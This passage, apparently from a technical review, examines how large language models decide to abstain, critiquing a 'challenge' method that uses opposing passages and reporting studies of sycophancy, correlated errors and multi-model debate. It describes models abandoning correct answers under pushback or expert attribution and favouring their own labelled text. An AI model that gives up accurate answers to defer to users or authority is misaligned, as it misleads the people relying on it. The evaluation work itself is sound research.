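| HellaSwag | Mistral-7B | 78% | 68% | 43% |
| | LLaMA2-70B | 79% | 50% | 39% |
| | ChatGPT | 80% | 38% | 6% |
| Propaganda | LLaMA2-70B | 69% | 79% | 84% |
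| | ChatGPT | 82% | 68% | 39% |

The F1 scores recomputed from these outcomes differ from the printed ones by .01 to .02 for Mistral-7B on HellaSwag and ChatGPT on propaganda, so those two rows are slightly less certain.

With ChatGPT, surviving the challenge was good evidence that an answer was right. On MMLU, 42% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 5% of those released. With self-reflection, 39% of the withheld answers and 25% of the released ones were wrong. But the challenge also withheld many correct answers in every test. On Knowledge Crosswords, the system answered only about 45 of the 1,007 puzzles, although ChatGPT would have solved nearly 600 of them.

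The weaker models gained much less, and on the harder tasks some gained nothing. Mistral-7B's answers to Knowledge Crosswords were wrong just as often when they survived the challenge as when they didn't. LLaMA2-70B's surviving answers on propaganda were wrong slightly more often than the withheld ones. A model with a firm misconception may repeat it despite every conflicting passage, and one that is guessing may keep its guess for no good reason. The passages may also be at fault, because a passage in favor of the right option helps only if the model writing it has enough knowledge to make a sensible case.

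The challenge method looks weaker on abstain accuracy than on reliable accuracy. With ChatGPT, its abstain accuracy was .441 on Knowledge Crosswords and .490 on HellaSwag, the lowest on each dataset among methods with a usable result. Answering every question would have scored .593 and .682. On this measure, the method beat both answering everything and answering nothing in only four of the 12 settings: Mistral-7B on MMLU and HellaSwag, ChatGPT on propaganda and, narrowly, LLaMA2-70B on HellaSwag.

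The challenge method may still be useful where reliability is paramount, as Feng and colleagues recommend, but it is hard to tell from their results whether it beats the alternatives even there. The baseline that uses token probabilities released about 77% of ChatGPT's MMLU answers, with a reliable accuracy of .774. Its cut-off was chosen to minimize the total number of wrong decisions on a tuning set, which doesn't favor caution. With a stricter cut-off, the same baseline would have released fewer answers and probably gotten a larger share of them right. A fair test would compare reliable accuracy at equal coverage, for example with each method releasing its safest 34% of answers.

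Mistral-7B's abstain accuracy under the challenge method also varied across MMLU's 57 subjects, from 25% to 87.5%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model's knowledge of each subject may explain this. But much of the spread could be chance, since the test used 1,000 questions, an average of fewer than 18 per subject. In a later comparison on more varied datasets, *Answering the Wrong Question* reports that the method's average abstain accuracy on four newer models was between .515 and .648.

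### Ambiguous questions and elections after the training data ends

The challenge method had the highest average abstention rate of any method on two sets of questions, one of ambiguous questions and one about 2023 elections. Feng and colleagues also used these two sets for the more-information prompt.

Challenging an answer can reveal a second reading of an ambiguous question that repeated sampling would miss. Suppose a user asks when *Casino Royale* came out and the model answers 2006. A passage about the 1967 film can change the answer without misleading the model, because 1967 is also correct for the question as asked. For the challenge to work, the program has to propose the second reading as an alternative, and the model has to change its answer for at least one other passage too.

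As with the more-information prompt, a high abstention rate is weak evidence that the method works without the rate on clear versions of the same questions for comparison. The challenge method withheld 66% to 95% of ChatGPT's answers even on the four ordinary datasets.

Feng and colleagues introduced the election set, ElectionQA23, in their paper. They collected the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages about elections held in 2023 and had ChatGPT write ten four-option multiple-choice questions about each election. They then removed poor or ambiguous questions by hand, which left 67 for tuning and 200 for testing. Wen and colleagues list all 200 test questions as calling for abstention.

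That label holds only for a model whose training data ends before 2023, and perhaps not for every question even then. The opening paragraph of such a page may include facts that were public well before the vote, such as the offices at stake, and a model can answer questions about those correctly. The set no longer works as intended for current models, because they may know the results. This kind of test needs new questions about events after the model's training data ends, and a check that older sources don't already answer them.

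Feng and colleagues also split Mistral-7B's results by continent. Several methods abstained least on elections in Africa and Asia, where the model tended to assume an outcome it couldn't have had information about. They raise this as a fairness problem, since users asking about these regions would receive more unfounded answers. The pattern is worth checking in any deployed system, but the evidence is thin. With 200 questions spread over five or six continents, each continent has only 30 or 40, so sampling error alone could move a rate by about 16 points in either direction. Results on questions about the same election are also likely to be correlated, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

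### Finding the weak step in a chain of facts

Some questions require a chain of facts, and a model may know all but one of them. If a check could identify the missing fact, the system could look up only that one. To test this, Feng and colleagues ran each abstention method separately on every step, or "hop", of three-hop Knowledge Crosswords puzzles.

They report that with their methods ChatGPT's final error rate was 67.2% to 81.2% lower than with the strongest baselines. The reduction is given as 82% or more in the caption to the same results, so its exact size is unclear. Some of it may come from answering less often, since the challenge method withheld 95% of ChatGPT's answers on the full set of puzzles.

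A second analysis compares the number of hops on which the challenge method abstained with the number the model got wrong.

| | Wrong on 1 hop | Wrong on 2 hops | Wrong on 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained on 1 hop | 351 | 153 | 12 |
| Abstained on 2 hops | 91 | 512 | 63 |
| Abstained on 3 hops | 30 | 20 | 156 |

The two numbers match in 73.4% of cases. Given the row and column totals, unrelated numbers would match about 39% of the time, so the check provides information about how much the model doesn't know. When the numbers differ, the method more often abstained on too few hops (16% of all cases) than on too many (10%).

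This does not locate the weak step, because the table compares totals and ignores position. A puzzle counts as a match even if the model failed on the first hop and the method abstained on the third. The table also has no row or column for zero, so it leaves out puzzles where the model got every hop right but the method abstained, and puzzles where the model failed but the method never abstained. These are the two errors a builder most needs to count. The table's 1,388 cases exceed the 1,007 puzzles in the test set, so they must come from more than one run, model or set of puzzles. A better test would record whether each hop's answer was right and whether the method abstained, then score the hops like any other set of questions.

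### Changing the wording of the prompts

Feng and colleagues tried three rewordings of the challenge prompts with Mistral-7B on MMLU.

| Prompt | Share answered | Reliable accuracy | Abstain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | .735 | .640 |
| Rewording 1 | 26% | .672 | .590 |
| Rewording 2 | 32% | .698 | .623 |
| Rewording 3 | 25% | .655 | .577 |

All four versions scored higher than answering every question, which would have scored about .50. The review method did no better than that with two of its three rewordings, so the challenge method holds up better to rewording here. But the original wording had the highest accuracy of both kinds, and with the worst rewording the share of released answers that were wrong rose from 27% to 35%. Anyone adapting the prompts to a new system should expect somewhat lower scores than the published ones and measure them again.

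Related checks are also sensitive to small changes in the prompt. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) tested six such checks, including self-reflection and the more-information prompt but not the challenge method. The researchers added extra spaces or typos, shuffled the answer options, or added one simple worked example. None of these changes affects what a model knows, so its decision whether to abstain should have stayed the same. With Mistral-7B on MMLU, shuffling the options reversed self-reflection's decision on 37% of questions.

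One of their measurements bears directly on the challenge method, although they didn't collect it for that purpose. For questions that a check accepted both with and without the worked example, they counted how often the model's answer stayed the same. For Mistral-7B, it did so only 63% to 80% of the time, depending on the check, even though the example was an easy question that added no relevant knowledge. Some of the changes that the challenge method counts may likewise come from the presence of extra text, regardless of what the text supports.

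A control run can separate the two effects. The program puts an unrelated passage of similar length above the question and asks it again. If the answer changes about as often as it does with challenge passages, the challenges are measuring how unstable the answer is when the prompt changes, and repeated sampling might give the same information for less money.

### Whether the challenge score is well calibrated

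The challenge method can also produce a graded score. When a passage changes the model's answer, the program takes the probability the model gave to its new answer. When the answer stays the same, the program takes one minus the probability of the original answer. The score is the average over all the passages. For example, if the answer changes twice, with probabilities of .9 and .8, and stays the same once, with a probability of .7, the score is the average of .9, .8 and .3, or about .67.

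Switching from the majority rule to a cut-off of .5 on the score can change whether the model abstains. If the answer changes twice with a probability of .5 and holds once with .95, the model abstains under the majority rule. The score is only .35, so with the cut-off the model answers.

Feng and colleagues conclude that their methods give well-calibrated scores, and they list the challenge method, the review method and asking the model for a confidence figure among the best performers. Their table of errors for eight methods with Mistral-7B doesn't support this for the challenge method.

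| Dataset | Error of the challenge score | Error of stated confidence | Rank of the challenge method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | .4484 | .1747 | 7th of 8 |
| Knowledge Crosswords | .3929 | .2664 | 5th of 8 |
| HellaSwag | .4014 | .2088 | 6th of 8 |
| Propaganda | .1935 | .3755 | 1st of 8 |

On MMLU, the challenge method had the second-largest error, after the single-model version of the review method. The challenge method did best on the propaganda task, but its average error over the four datasets was .359, compared with .256 for stated confidence.

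The likely cause is that models tend to give a high probability to whichever option they pick. If a model confidently changes its answer three times, the score is close to 1, which should mean that abstaining is almost certainly right. On MMLU, however, only 60% of Mistral-7B's answers that the method withheld were wrong. The score may still rank questions usefully, but a score of .9 does not mean a 90% chance that the proposed answer is wrong.

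Wang and Stengel-Eskin instead treat this suggestibility as a bias in the model's stated confidence and try to remove it. The model generates alternative answers and rates its confidence in each answer separately, and the program divides its confidence in the proposed answer by the total. If a model is 60% confident that an actor was born in 1980 and also 60% confident in 1990, the total is 120% and the corrected confidence in 1980 is 50%. A model that firmly rejects every alternative keeps its original confidence, because the correction depends on how strongly it accepts them. The final score averages the corrected confidence with the agreement across repeated samples. Compared with the best existing method, it cut calibration error by an average of .077 on one set of factual questions and .092 on a harder one.

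## Why a challenge can give the wrong verdict

The challenge method treats a changed answer as a sign of doubt and an unchanged answer as a sign of knowledge, but either inference can be wrong. A persuasive passage can make a model give up a correct answer. A wrong answer can survive because the model that writes the passages, or the one that reviews the answer, makes the same mistake.

### When a right answer gives way

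In early experiments, models mostly ignored passages that contradicted their answers, which suggested that they rely on what they learned in training. Researchers usually made these passages by taking text that supported the model's answer and swapping one name for another, so a passage might call London the capital of the United States and then mention the Washington Monument. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models ignored the passages because the editing was clumsy. They had each model answer from memory and write a passage supporting its answer, then had ChatGPT write a coherent passage from scratch supporting a different answer. To exclude guesses, they kept only questions on which the model repeated its answer after rereading its own passage.

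The models usually abandoned even these firm answers when they saw only opposing text. On a set of questions about people, places and works, GPT-4 kept its original answer only 8.9% of the time, and ChatGPT 3.7%, after seeing two opposing passages and no supporting ones. With one passage on each side, the figures rose to 65.4% and 43.0%. The challenge method uses the riskier arrangement, since it shows the model only the opposing text.

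These figures measure persuasion, and not every switch made the answer worse. ChatGPT had answered fewer than half of the original questions correctly, so some of the opposing passages were true. The prompt also told the models to answer from the evidence provided.

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test on 2,052 MMLU questions. A model wrote an argument for a wrong option. In a new session, the same model answered the question and, if it was right, read the argument and answered again. They told the model only that the reasoning supported another choice, without hinting that a user disagreed. In a second version, they added that the model itself had written the argument in an earlier session.

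The last column of the table gives an estimate of how many right answers the challenge method would withhold if three anonymous arguments acted independently. The estimate uses the formula from the previous section.

| Model | Gave up a right answer, anonymous argument | Gave up a right answer, argument labeled as its own | Estimated share of right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | 8% |
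| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | over 99% |

Assuming independence gives an optimistic estimate for the steadier models. If the same questions give way to every passage, the method would withhold about 23% of GPT-5.1's right answers instead of 14%. With Llama-3.1-8B, it would withhold nearly every answer. The method needs wrong answers to give way more often than right ones, and the experiment can't show whether they do because it covers only right answers.

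How often a challenge overturns a right answer also depends on the subject. Averaged over the models, arguments overturned 20.9% of right answers in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes. A check tuned on arithmetic could therefore withhold most of the right answers in law or ethics.

A model's willingness to write false arguments is a poor predictor of its resistance to them. Llama-3.1-8B refused to write 41% of the arguments, more than any other model, but changed its answer in response to almost all of the ones it read. Refusals also create a problem for the challenge method, because an argument that was never written can't change an answer. When a model refuses, the program should request another argument or log the challenge as incomplete, rather than count the answer as having survived.

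### Pushback without an argument

A model may change its answer merely because someone objects. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that, after pushback, two small models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, but from a wrong answer to the right one in only 12.5% and 14.0%. The imbalance shrinks with model size. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), the two rates were about equal once models reached 7 to 8 billion parameters.

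Neither rate shows how well a challenge would separate right answers from wrong ones. A wrong answer that changes to a different wrong answer doesn't count as a recovery, but it would trigger abstention under the challenge method.

A model can also withdraw its answer without giving another. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* reports that plain objections made one 1.5-billion-parameter model switch to wrong answers more often than emotional ones did. When withdrawn answers were counted too, emotional objections had the higher total, although that difference could be chance. A program that compares answers by exact match would record "I'm not sure" as a change, so its log should distinguish withdrawals from switches.

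Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models with two kinds of pushback. The user either asserted the opposite verdict or disputed the answer without proposing another. Each test had a control that asked the question again with the user's remark deleted. The main set was 240 short moral stories with no official right answer, so a changed answer was not necessarily an error.

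How a model ranked under one kind of pushback was almost unrelated to how it ranked under the other. A fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its answer 38 percentage points more often, but a mild dispute added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the dispute had the larger effect, adding 22 points compared with 13 for the opinion. A model that rarely changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?" may therefore still change it readily when a passage names an alternative, so a builder has to test the wording that the system will use.

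These results partly support the idea behind the challenge method. The effect of pushback was almost 40 points larger on stories where a model's repeated answers were split than on stories where all 21 answers agreed. But the unanimous cases were so much more common that they contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that opposing opinions moved most. Opposing opinions didn't move Claude Opus 5 even on stories where its answers were split. If a model is equally unmoved by written passages, the challenge method will never withhold its answers.

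On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers without any pushback. A control run like the one described in the previous section would reveal such changes.

### How the source and the wording change the result

A wrong answer misleads models more when it appears to come from an expert. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to diagnose 1,035 medical cases, then presented the same wrong diagnosis as the view of either experienced clinicians or neighbors with no medical training. Every model's final accuracy was lower when the diagnosis was attributed to clinicians, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. The two prompts differed in more than the source, so a control on GPT-5-mini changed only the description of who gave the advice. The model's accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians as the source and 71.8% with neighbors.

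The prompts allowed the models to abstain, but when the models gave up a right diagnosis, they usually replaced it with a wrong one. After the clinicians' advice, GPT-5-mini replaced 116 right diagnoses with wrong ones and withdrew another 43. Of the 116 replacements, 87.9% were the disease named in the advice. It is therefore safer for the program to treat a changed answer as a reason to abstain than to rely on the model to abstain when asked to reconsider.

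*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions and varied how the user presented an opinion. Whether the user claimed to be an expert changed average accuracy by at most 2 points, but attributing a wrong answer to an outside expert lowered it by 16 points. Answers attributed to another AI were less persuasive than those attributed to people or articles, which is mildly reassuring for systems in which models comment on each other.

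The wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" had the largest effect, lowering accuracy from .57 to .28. Seo and colleagues interpret this as the influence of a shared opinion. But the question can also be taken literally, and some of the drop may come from correctly repeating what the prompt said "we" think.

Kim and Khashabi (2025) found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models endorsed a user's counterargument more readily when it came as a follow-up than when they saw both answers side by side. Casual objections swayed the models more than formal critiques, and detailed reasoning made a rebuttal more persuasive even when its conclusion was wrong. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that length had a less consistent effect. Lengthening the challenge from one sentence to ten raised the rate of lost answers by about 10 points in two of the smaller Qwen models but made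 no significant difference in the steadiest models.

Reasoning models show some of the same weaknesses. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) attributes 44% of Grok-4.1's failures under repeated pushback to adopting a wrong answer the user suggested. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes cases where the written reasoning stays correct while the final answer changes, and in such cases the change is poor evidence that the model lacked the knowledge.

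### When a wrong answer survives

A model reviewing an answer can't flag an error that it would make itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this might happen. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

On Helm, a public leaderboard with answers from 71 models to four-option questions, two models that both answered wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42.3%, against 12.7% for random picks.

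The random baseline assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true of a well-written test. Some shared "errors" also come from faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option, and in six of those seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. Most of the 160 questions had a valid answer, so such faults explain only the extreme cases. The reason two models choose the same wrong option doesn't matter for abstention, because the second model will approve the first one's mistake either way.

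Picking a reviewer from another company gives limited protection against shared mistakes. After accounting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often on Helm, and 7 points more often on Hugging Face, than two models from different companies. A shared architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. Accurate models make fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they agreed with each other more often than weak models did, even across companies.

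### What a second opinion is worth

Shared errors weaken a check. In an invented example, two models each answer 70% of 1,000 questions correctly. The system releases the first model's answer if the second model gives the same one, and abstains otherwise. Without the check, it would release all 300 of the first model's wrong answers.

| Questions both get wrong | Same wrong answer when both err | Wrong answers stopped | Right answers withheld | Reliable accuracy | Shared-error rate |
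|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 33% | 270 | 210 | 94% | .06 |
| 90 | 60% | 246 | 210 | 90% | .11 |
| 200 | 60% | 180 | 100 | 83% | .30 |
| 250 | 90% | 75 | 50 | 74% | .64 |

In the top row, the models err independently and choose wrong options at random. Each errs on 30% of the questions, so both err on 9%, or 90 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 30 of those. The check stops the other 270 errors. In the next row, the models give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the rate Kim and colleagues measured, and the check misses 24 more errors. In the lower rows, the models also tend to err on the same questions, and in the bottom row the check stops only a quarter of the errors.

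Shared errors have one benefit, which is that the models also share more right answers, so the check withholds fewer of them. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the third row is the best of the four, because there the check withholds 80 more wrong answers than right ones. If each wrong answer loses 10 points, the gain over always answering falls steadily from 2,490 points in the top row to 700 in the bottom row.

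A builder therefore needs to know how often both models in a pair fail, and how often they fail in the same way. Kim and colleagues' average covers only the second. The last column of the table combines the two, using a measure from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). It divides the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. In that paper's example, the measure ranged from .021 to .465 across four pairs of models answering graduate-level science questions. Some pairs would thus make useful checks and others poor ones, and a few hundred questions with known answers are enough to tell them apart roughly.

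### Whether models favor their own text

*Answering the Wrong Question* lists self-bias among the risks of using several models to decide when to abstain. If a model prefers its own writing, it will approve too many wrong answers when it reviews itself. The evidence for such a preference depends on how "its own writing" is defined.

Labeling a text as a model's own writing makes it more persuasive to that model. In the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, the label increased the rate at which all seven models abandoned right answers, by an average of 7.1 points. The increase was largest in Qwen3.5-4B, at 18.7 points, and only about 1 point in Gemma-4-26B.

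When the arguments were unlabeled, the models showed no general preference for their own. Ten-sentence arguments by other models overturned 48.6% of right answers on average, and a model's own arguments overturned 50.2%. GPT-5.1 was more swayed by its own arguments, which overturned 21.3% of its right answers, compared with 15.5% for other models' arguments. But GPT-5.1's arguments were also among the most effective against other models, so their quality could explain the difference.

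A judge model can seem to favor another model when the two make the same errors. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. The judge never read the other models' prose, but their wrong answers were marked right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Fang and colleagues tested for self-preference because GPT-5-mini was both a judge and one of the models under test. Two physicians agreed with its grading of its own answers 78.9% of the time and with its grading of other models' answers 81.0% of the time. These similar rates don't suggest a large bias, but the comparison included only ten of GPT-5-mini's own answers. The grading task was also narrow, since GPT-5-mini only had to match each diagnosis to a listed option.

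### Debate over several rounds

In a multi-round debate, several models answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again, in the hope that good arguments will win. In the study of prediction markets described earlier, accuracy fell when three different models did this. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) examined a simpler case with better controls.

They ran teams of ten identical copies of a small model for three rounds and took the most common final answer as the team's answer. In the debate condition, each copy read the answers and reasoning of the other nine before revising its own. In the self-correction condition, each copy saw only its own previous answer. A third condition inserted reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether any extra text would have the same effect as relevant arguments. The tests were GSM-Hard, which has word problems with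 large numbers, and a set of difficult MMLU subjects. The table shows team accuracy.

| Test | Model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Hard MMLU subjects | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
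| | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate did worse than self-correction in all six comparisons, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In five of six cases, models did better when shown reasoning about other problems than when shown relevant arguments. That reasoning was coherent and may have contained useful calculation steps, but the result still doesn't support the idea that the content of the relevant arguments helped.

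Many of the right answers lost in debate were present at the start. On a third of the GSM-Hard trials, Ministral solved the problem through self-correction but not through debate. In 96% of those trials, at least one of the ten copies started the debate with the right answer, and in 56%, a majority did. Overall, a copy of Ministral that had the right answer changed it 70% of the time after reading the other copies' responses.

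Ministral's collapse probably overstates the danger of debate. In a pilot with a limit of 350 tokens per reply, debate led the model to write longer replies that hit the limit, and 82% of its answers on the MMLU subjects were unusable. The researchers raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for those subjects but kept 350 for GSM-Hard, so many of the answers that Ministral "abandoned" on GSM-Hard may have been cut off. With the higher limit on the MMLU subjects, debate trailed self-correction by only 3 points.

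Qwen's results are more dependable because its GSM-Hard test had 1,017 problems. Only self-correction solved the problem in 5.6% of trials, and only debate solved it in 3.4%, so debate lost slightly more correct answers than it gained.

On the MMLU subjects, copies of Qwen gave up 12.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. These percentages apply to groups of different sizes. If about 60% of the copies were right, each round would lose 7.7 right answers per 100 copies and gain 7.6. Bertalanič and Fortuna count the two rates as a gain for the individual copies and blame the final vote for the poor result, but at 60% accuracy there would be little gain for the vote to undo.

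They also point to the gap between how often any copy had the right answer and how often the team chose it. With debate on GSM-Hard, the gap was 5.7 points for Qwen and 9.3 for Llama. From their figures, the gaps with self-correction work out to be larger, at 9.3 and 13.7 points. Only Ministral had a larger gap with debate, so the gap alone is weak evidence that debate makes teams discard right answers. Better evidence is that fewer right answers remained among the copies after debate. In the last round, at least one copy of Qwen was right in 64.5% of the debates, compared with 70.3% under self-correction.

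The most worrying result for abstention is that, on the MMLU subjects, debate raised the share of Qwen's copies that backed the winning answer from 81.7% to 90.1%, while the team's accuracy fell by 6 points. A system that answers when its models agree would answer more questions after a debate and get more of them wrong.

The models were small, with identical training and no assigned roles. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model conformed even more in a preliminary run, but the study doesn't show how frontier models or mixed teams would behave.

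### Remedies and how they have fared

Mixing model families has had modest results. *MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a system in which reviewers comment separately and a lead reviewer accepts the answer or sends it back for revision. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a Mixtral model scored 46.4% when GPT-3.5 filled all the reviewing roles and 44.0% when Mixtral filled them itself. With about 300 answers per setup, the 2.4-point gap could easily be chance. When GPT-3.5 supplied the reviewers but Mixtral was the lead reviewer, the score was only 41.7%. The experiment measured corrected answers, not abstentions.

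Challenges drawn from different model families can overturn more right answers. Nikeghbal and colleagues collected arguments from all seven models and kept the most effective one for each question. These arguments overturned 61.5% of right answers on average, compared with 50.2% when each model faced only its own arguments. Varied challengers may also catch more errors, but the experiment couldn't test this because it included no wrong answers. Harsh reviewers carry a similar risk. When Wang and colleagues told reviewers to adopt personas, some of them aggressive, accuracy fell in 11 of 15 combinations of model and test. They noticed that aggressive reviewers often raised needless objections to right answers.

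Keeping reviewers apart more clearly saves tokens. In the same study, separate reviews used about half as many as debate and were roughly as accurate. With GPT-4o-mini on GPQA, the review system scored 48.3% using 7,903 tokens per question, and debate scored 47.5% using 17,083.

Hiding who wrote a passage is easy and helps models keep right answers. Removing the "you wrote this" label prevented the average loss of 7.1 points, and in Fang and colleagues' control, describing the advisers as neighbors instead of clinicians reduced GPT-5-mini's loss by about 7 points. But GPT-5.1 still abandoned 23.4% of its right answers after seeing anonymous arguments, so hiding the author removes only a small part of the problem. It might also make models keep more of their wrong answers, which neither test measured. A builder could also replace the "Knowledge" label in the challenge prompt with a more neutral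 one, such as "a passage that may be wrong".

A system can also hide the tally of reviewers' votes from the judge. Fang and colleagues told models that one to four of five clinicians supported the right diagnosis and that the rest supported the wrong one. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 62.4% with one supporter to 90.0% with four, although the medical facts stayed the same. A judge that sees the tally may also follow it, which helps when the majority is right but hurts when it is wrong.

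Showing both sides together also protects right answers. Results from Xie and colleagues and from Kim and Khashabi support this, and Fang and colleagues found that naming the right diagnosis alongside the wrong one raised accuracy by 8 to 56 points in three models. In the challenge method, the program would place a passage supporting the proposed answer next to the one against it. But a wrong answer would get a supporting passage too. Xie and colleagues saw models favor the side that matched their original answer, whether or not it was correct, so this change could keep more right answers from being rejected but also lead to more wrong ones being accepted.

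The remaining option is to let only outside evidence overturn an answer. A passage that a model writes from memory contains no new information about the world, however well it reads. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a right answer under pushback that adds no information from correcting a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. A single measure of how often a model changes its answer would combine the two. According to the paper's title, suppressing the first can weaken the second. A builder who chooses or trains a model to keep its answers under pushback should therefore also check that it still responds to good evidence.

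Outside evidence helps only if the model can judge it. When Xie and colleagues gave models a single irrelevant passage, Llama2-7B gave an irrelevant answer 92% of the time, compared with 18% for ChatGPT, which usually chose "uncertain". Those models date from 2023, but false or misleading documents still cause problems for newer ones, as earlier sections describe. The 2024 tests of the challenge method used only passages written by models, so they don't show whether passages from checked sources would better separate right answers from wrong ones.

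## Results on newer models and reasoning models

Feng and colleagues tested the review and challenge methods on models from 2023. In April 2026, *Answering the Wrong Question* repeated the comparison on four newer models. Two, Microsoft's phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, answer directly. The other two are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They are OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and a version of Qwen2.5-32B that DeepSeek trained to reason.

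### The re-test

The researchers used nine datasets with up to 3,500 questions each and ran every test three times with different random seeds. Six datasets contain only answerable questions, and four of those also appeared in the 2024 tests. The other three, UMWP, Quail and BBQ, mix answerable and unanswerable questions. UMWP consists of math word problems, Quail tests reading comprehension, and BBQ has questions that describe people in ways that invite a stereotyped guess.

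The table shows average abstain accuracy over all nine datasets. Trace Inversion is the paper's own method.

| Method | phi-4 | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek's version of Qwen | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | .506 | .560 | .591 | .563 |
| COOPERATE | .506 | .512 | .604 | .611 |
| COMPETE | .519 | .624 | .515 | .648 |
| Trace Inversion | .702 | .738 | .733 | .762 |

COMPETE was the best of the older methods on three models but the worst on DeepSeek's. There it scored .784 on MMLU but averaged only .373 on Knowledge Crosswords, HellaSwag and Quail. Self-reflection and COOPERATE both did better on DeepSeek's model than on the original Qwen, so the reasoning training may have hurt COMPETE in particular, though one pair of models is too little evidence to be sure.

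The test differed from the 2024 one. The model under test wrote its own challenge passages and played all three reviewers, so it could repeat its own mistakes. The printed challenge prompt tells the model to answer using the passage and omits the permission to ignore wrong information, which probably makes the model change its answer more often. Like the 2024 template, the prompt leaves out the majority vote over several alternatives. The researchers did not test the more-information prompt.

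Abstain accuracy depends on how often the model is right before any check. The paper doesn't report this, but its abstain accuracy and reliable accuracy figures set an upper limit on it. With Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, COMPETE had an abstain accuracy of .688, so 31.2% of its decisions to answer or abstain were wrong. Its reliable accuracy was .594, so 40.6% of the answers it released were wrong. Those wrong answers made up at most 31.2% of all decisions, so COMPETE released at most 77% of its answers. Qwen's accuracy before the check was therefore at most 46%.

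If all the older methods started from the same answers, the same calculation gives limits of about 53% for phi-4, 71% for DeepSeek's model and 75% for gpt-oss-120b. COMPETE's abstain accuracy on MMLU was above the limit for all four models, so it beat answering every question. In 2024, it did so on MMLU with only one of three models.

But these limits are suspiciously low, since ChatGPT, an older model than Qwen2.5-32B, got about 70% of the MMLU questions right in the 2024 tests. The cap of 1,024 tokens per reply or errors in reading the answers may have lowered Qwen's accuracy. A check has more errors to catch when a model is less accurate, so these results may overstate how much COMPETE would help in normal use.

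The five older methods, two of which use confidence scores, still did worse on datasets that included unanswerable questions than on answerable datasets of a similar type. On average they lost 13.5 points on UMWP, 20.5 on Quail and 16.0 on BBQ. COOPERATE lost 32 points on Quail, while COMPETE lost only 7.5 there but 19.6 on BBQ. Trace Inversion lost between 3.5 and 6.8 points.

Asking the models to reason step by step made the older methods worse. The paper reports an average loss of 2.6 points in abstain accuracy, but its totals for each model imply a loss of about 5. By those totals, COMPETE lost 5.2 points and COOPERATE lost 3.1. Builders who turn on step-by-step reasoning to get better answers should therefore retest the abstention check.

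### Trace Inversion: rebuilding the question

Trace Inversion is based on the idea that a model often fails to abstain because it has answered a slightly different question. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. The program gives the same model only the reasoning and asks it to reconstruct the question.
3. Three tests compare the reconstructed question with the original. The system abstains if at least two of them find a mismatch.

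One test measures the similarity between the two questions' sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Another prompts the model to say whether the questions have the same framing, intent and context. The third uses Granite Guardian, an IBM model for checking outputs, to judge whether the original question supports the reconstructed one.

In one BBQ item, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't give the answer. gpt-oss-120b reconstructed the question as who was "more likely" to be uncomfortable, which can be answered with a stereotype. The embedding test did not detect this small change, but Granite Guardian did.

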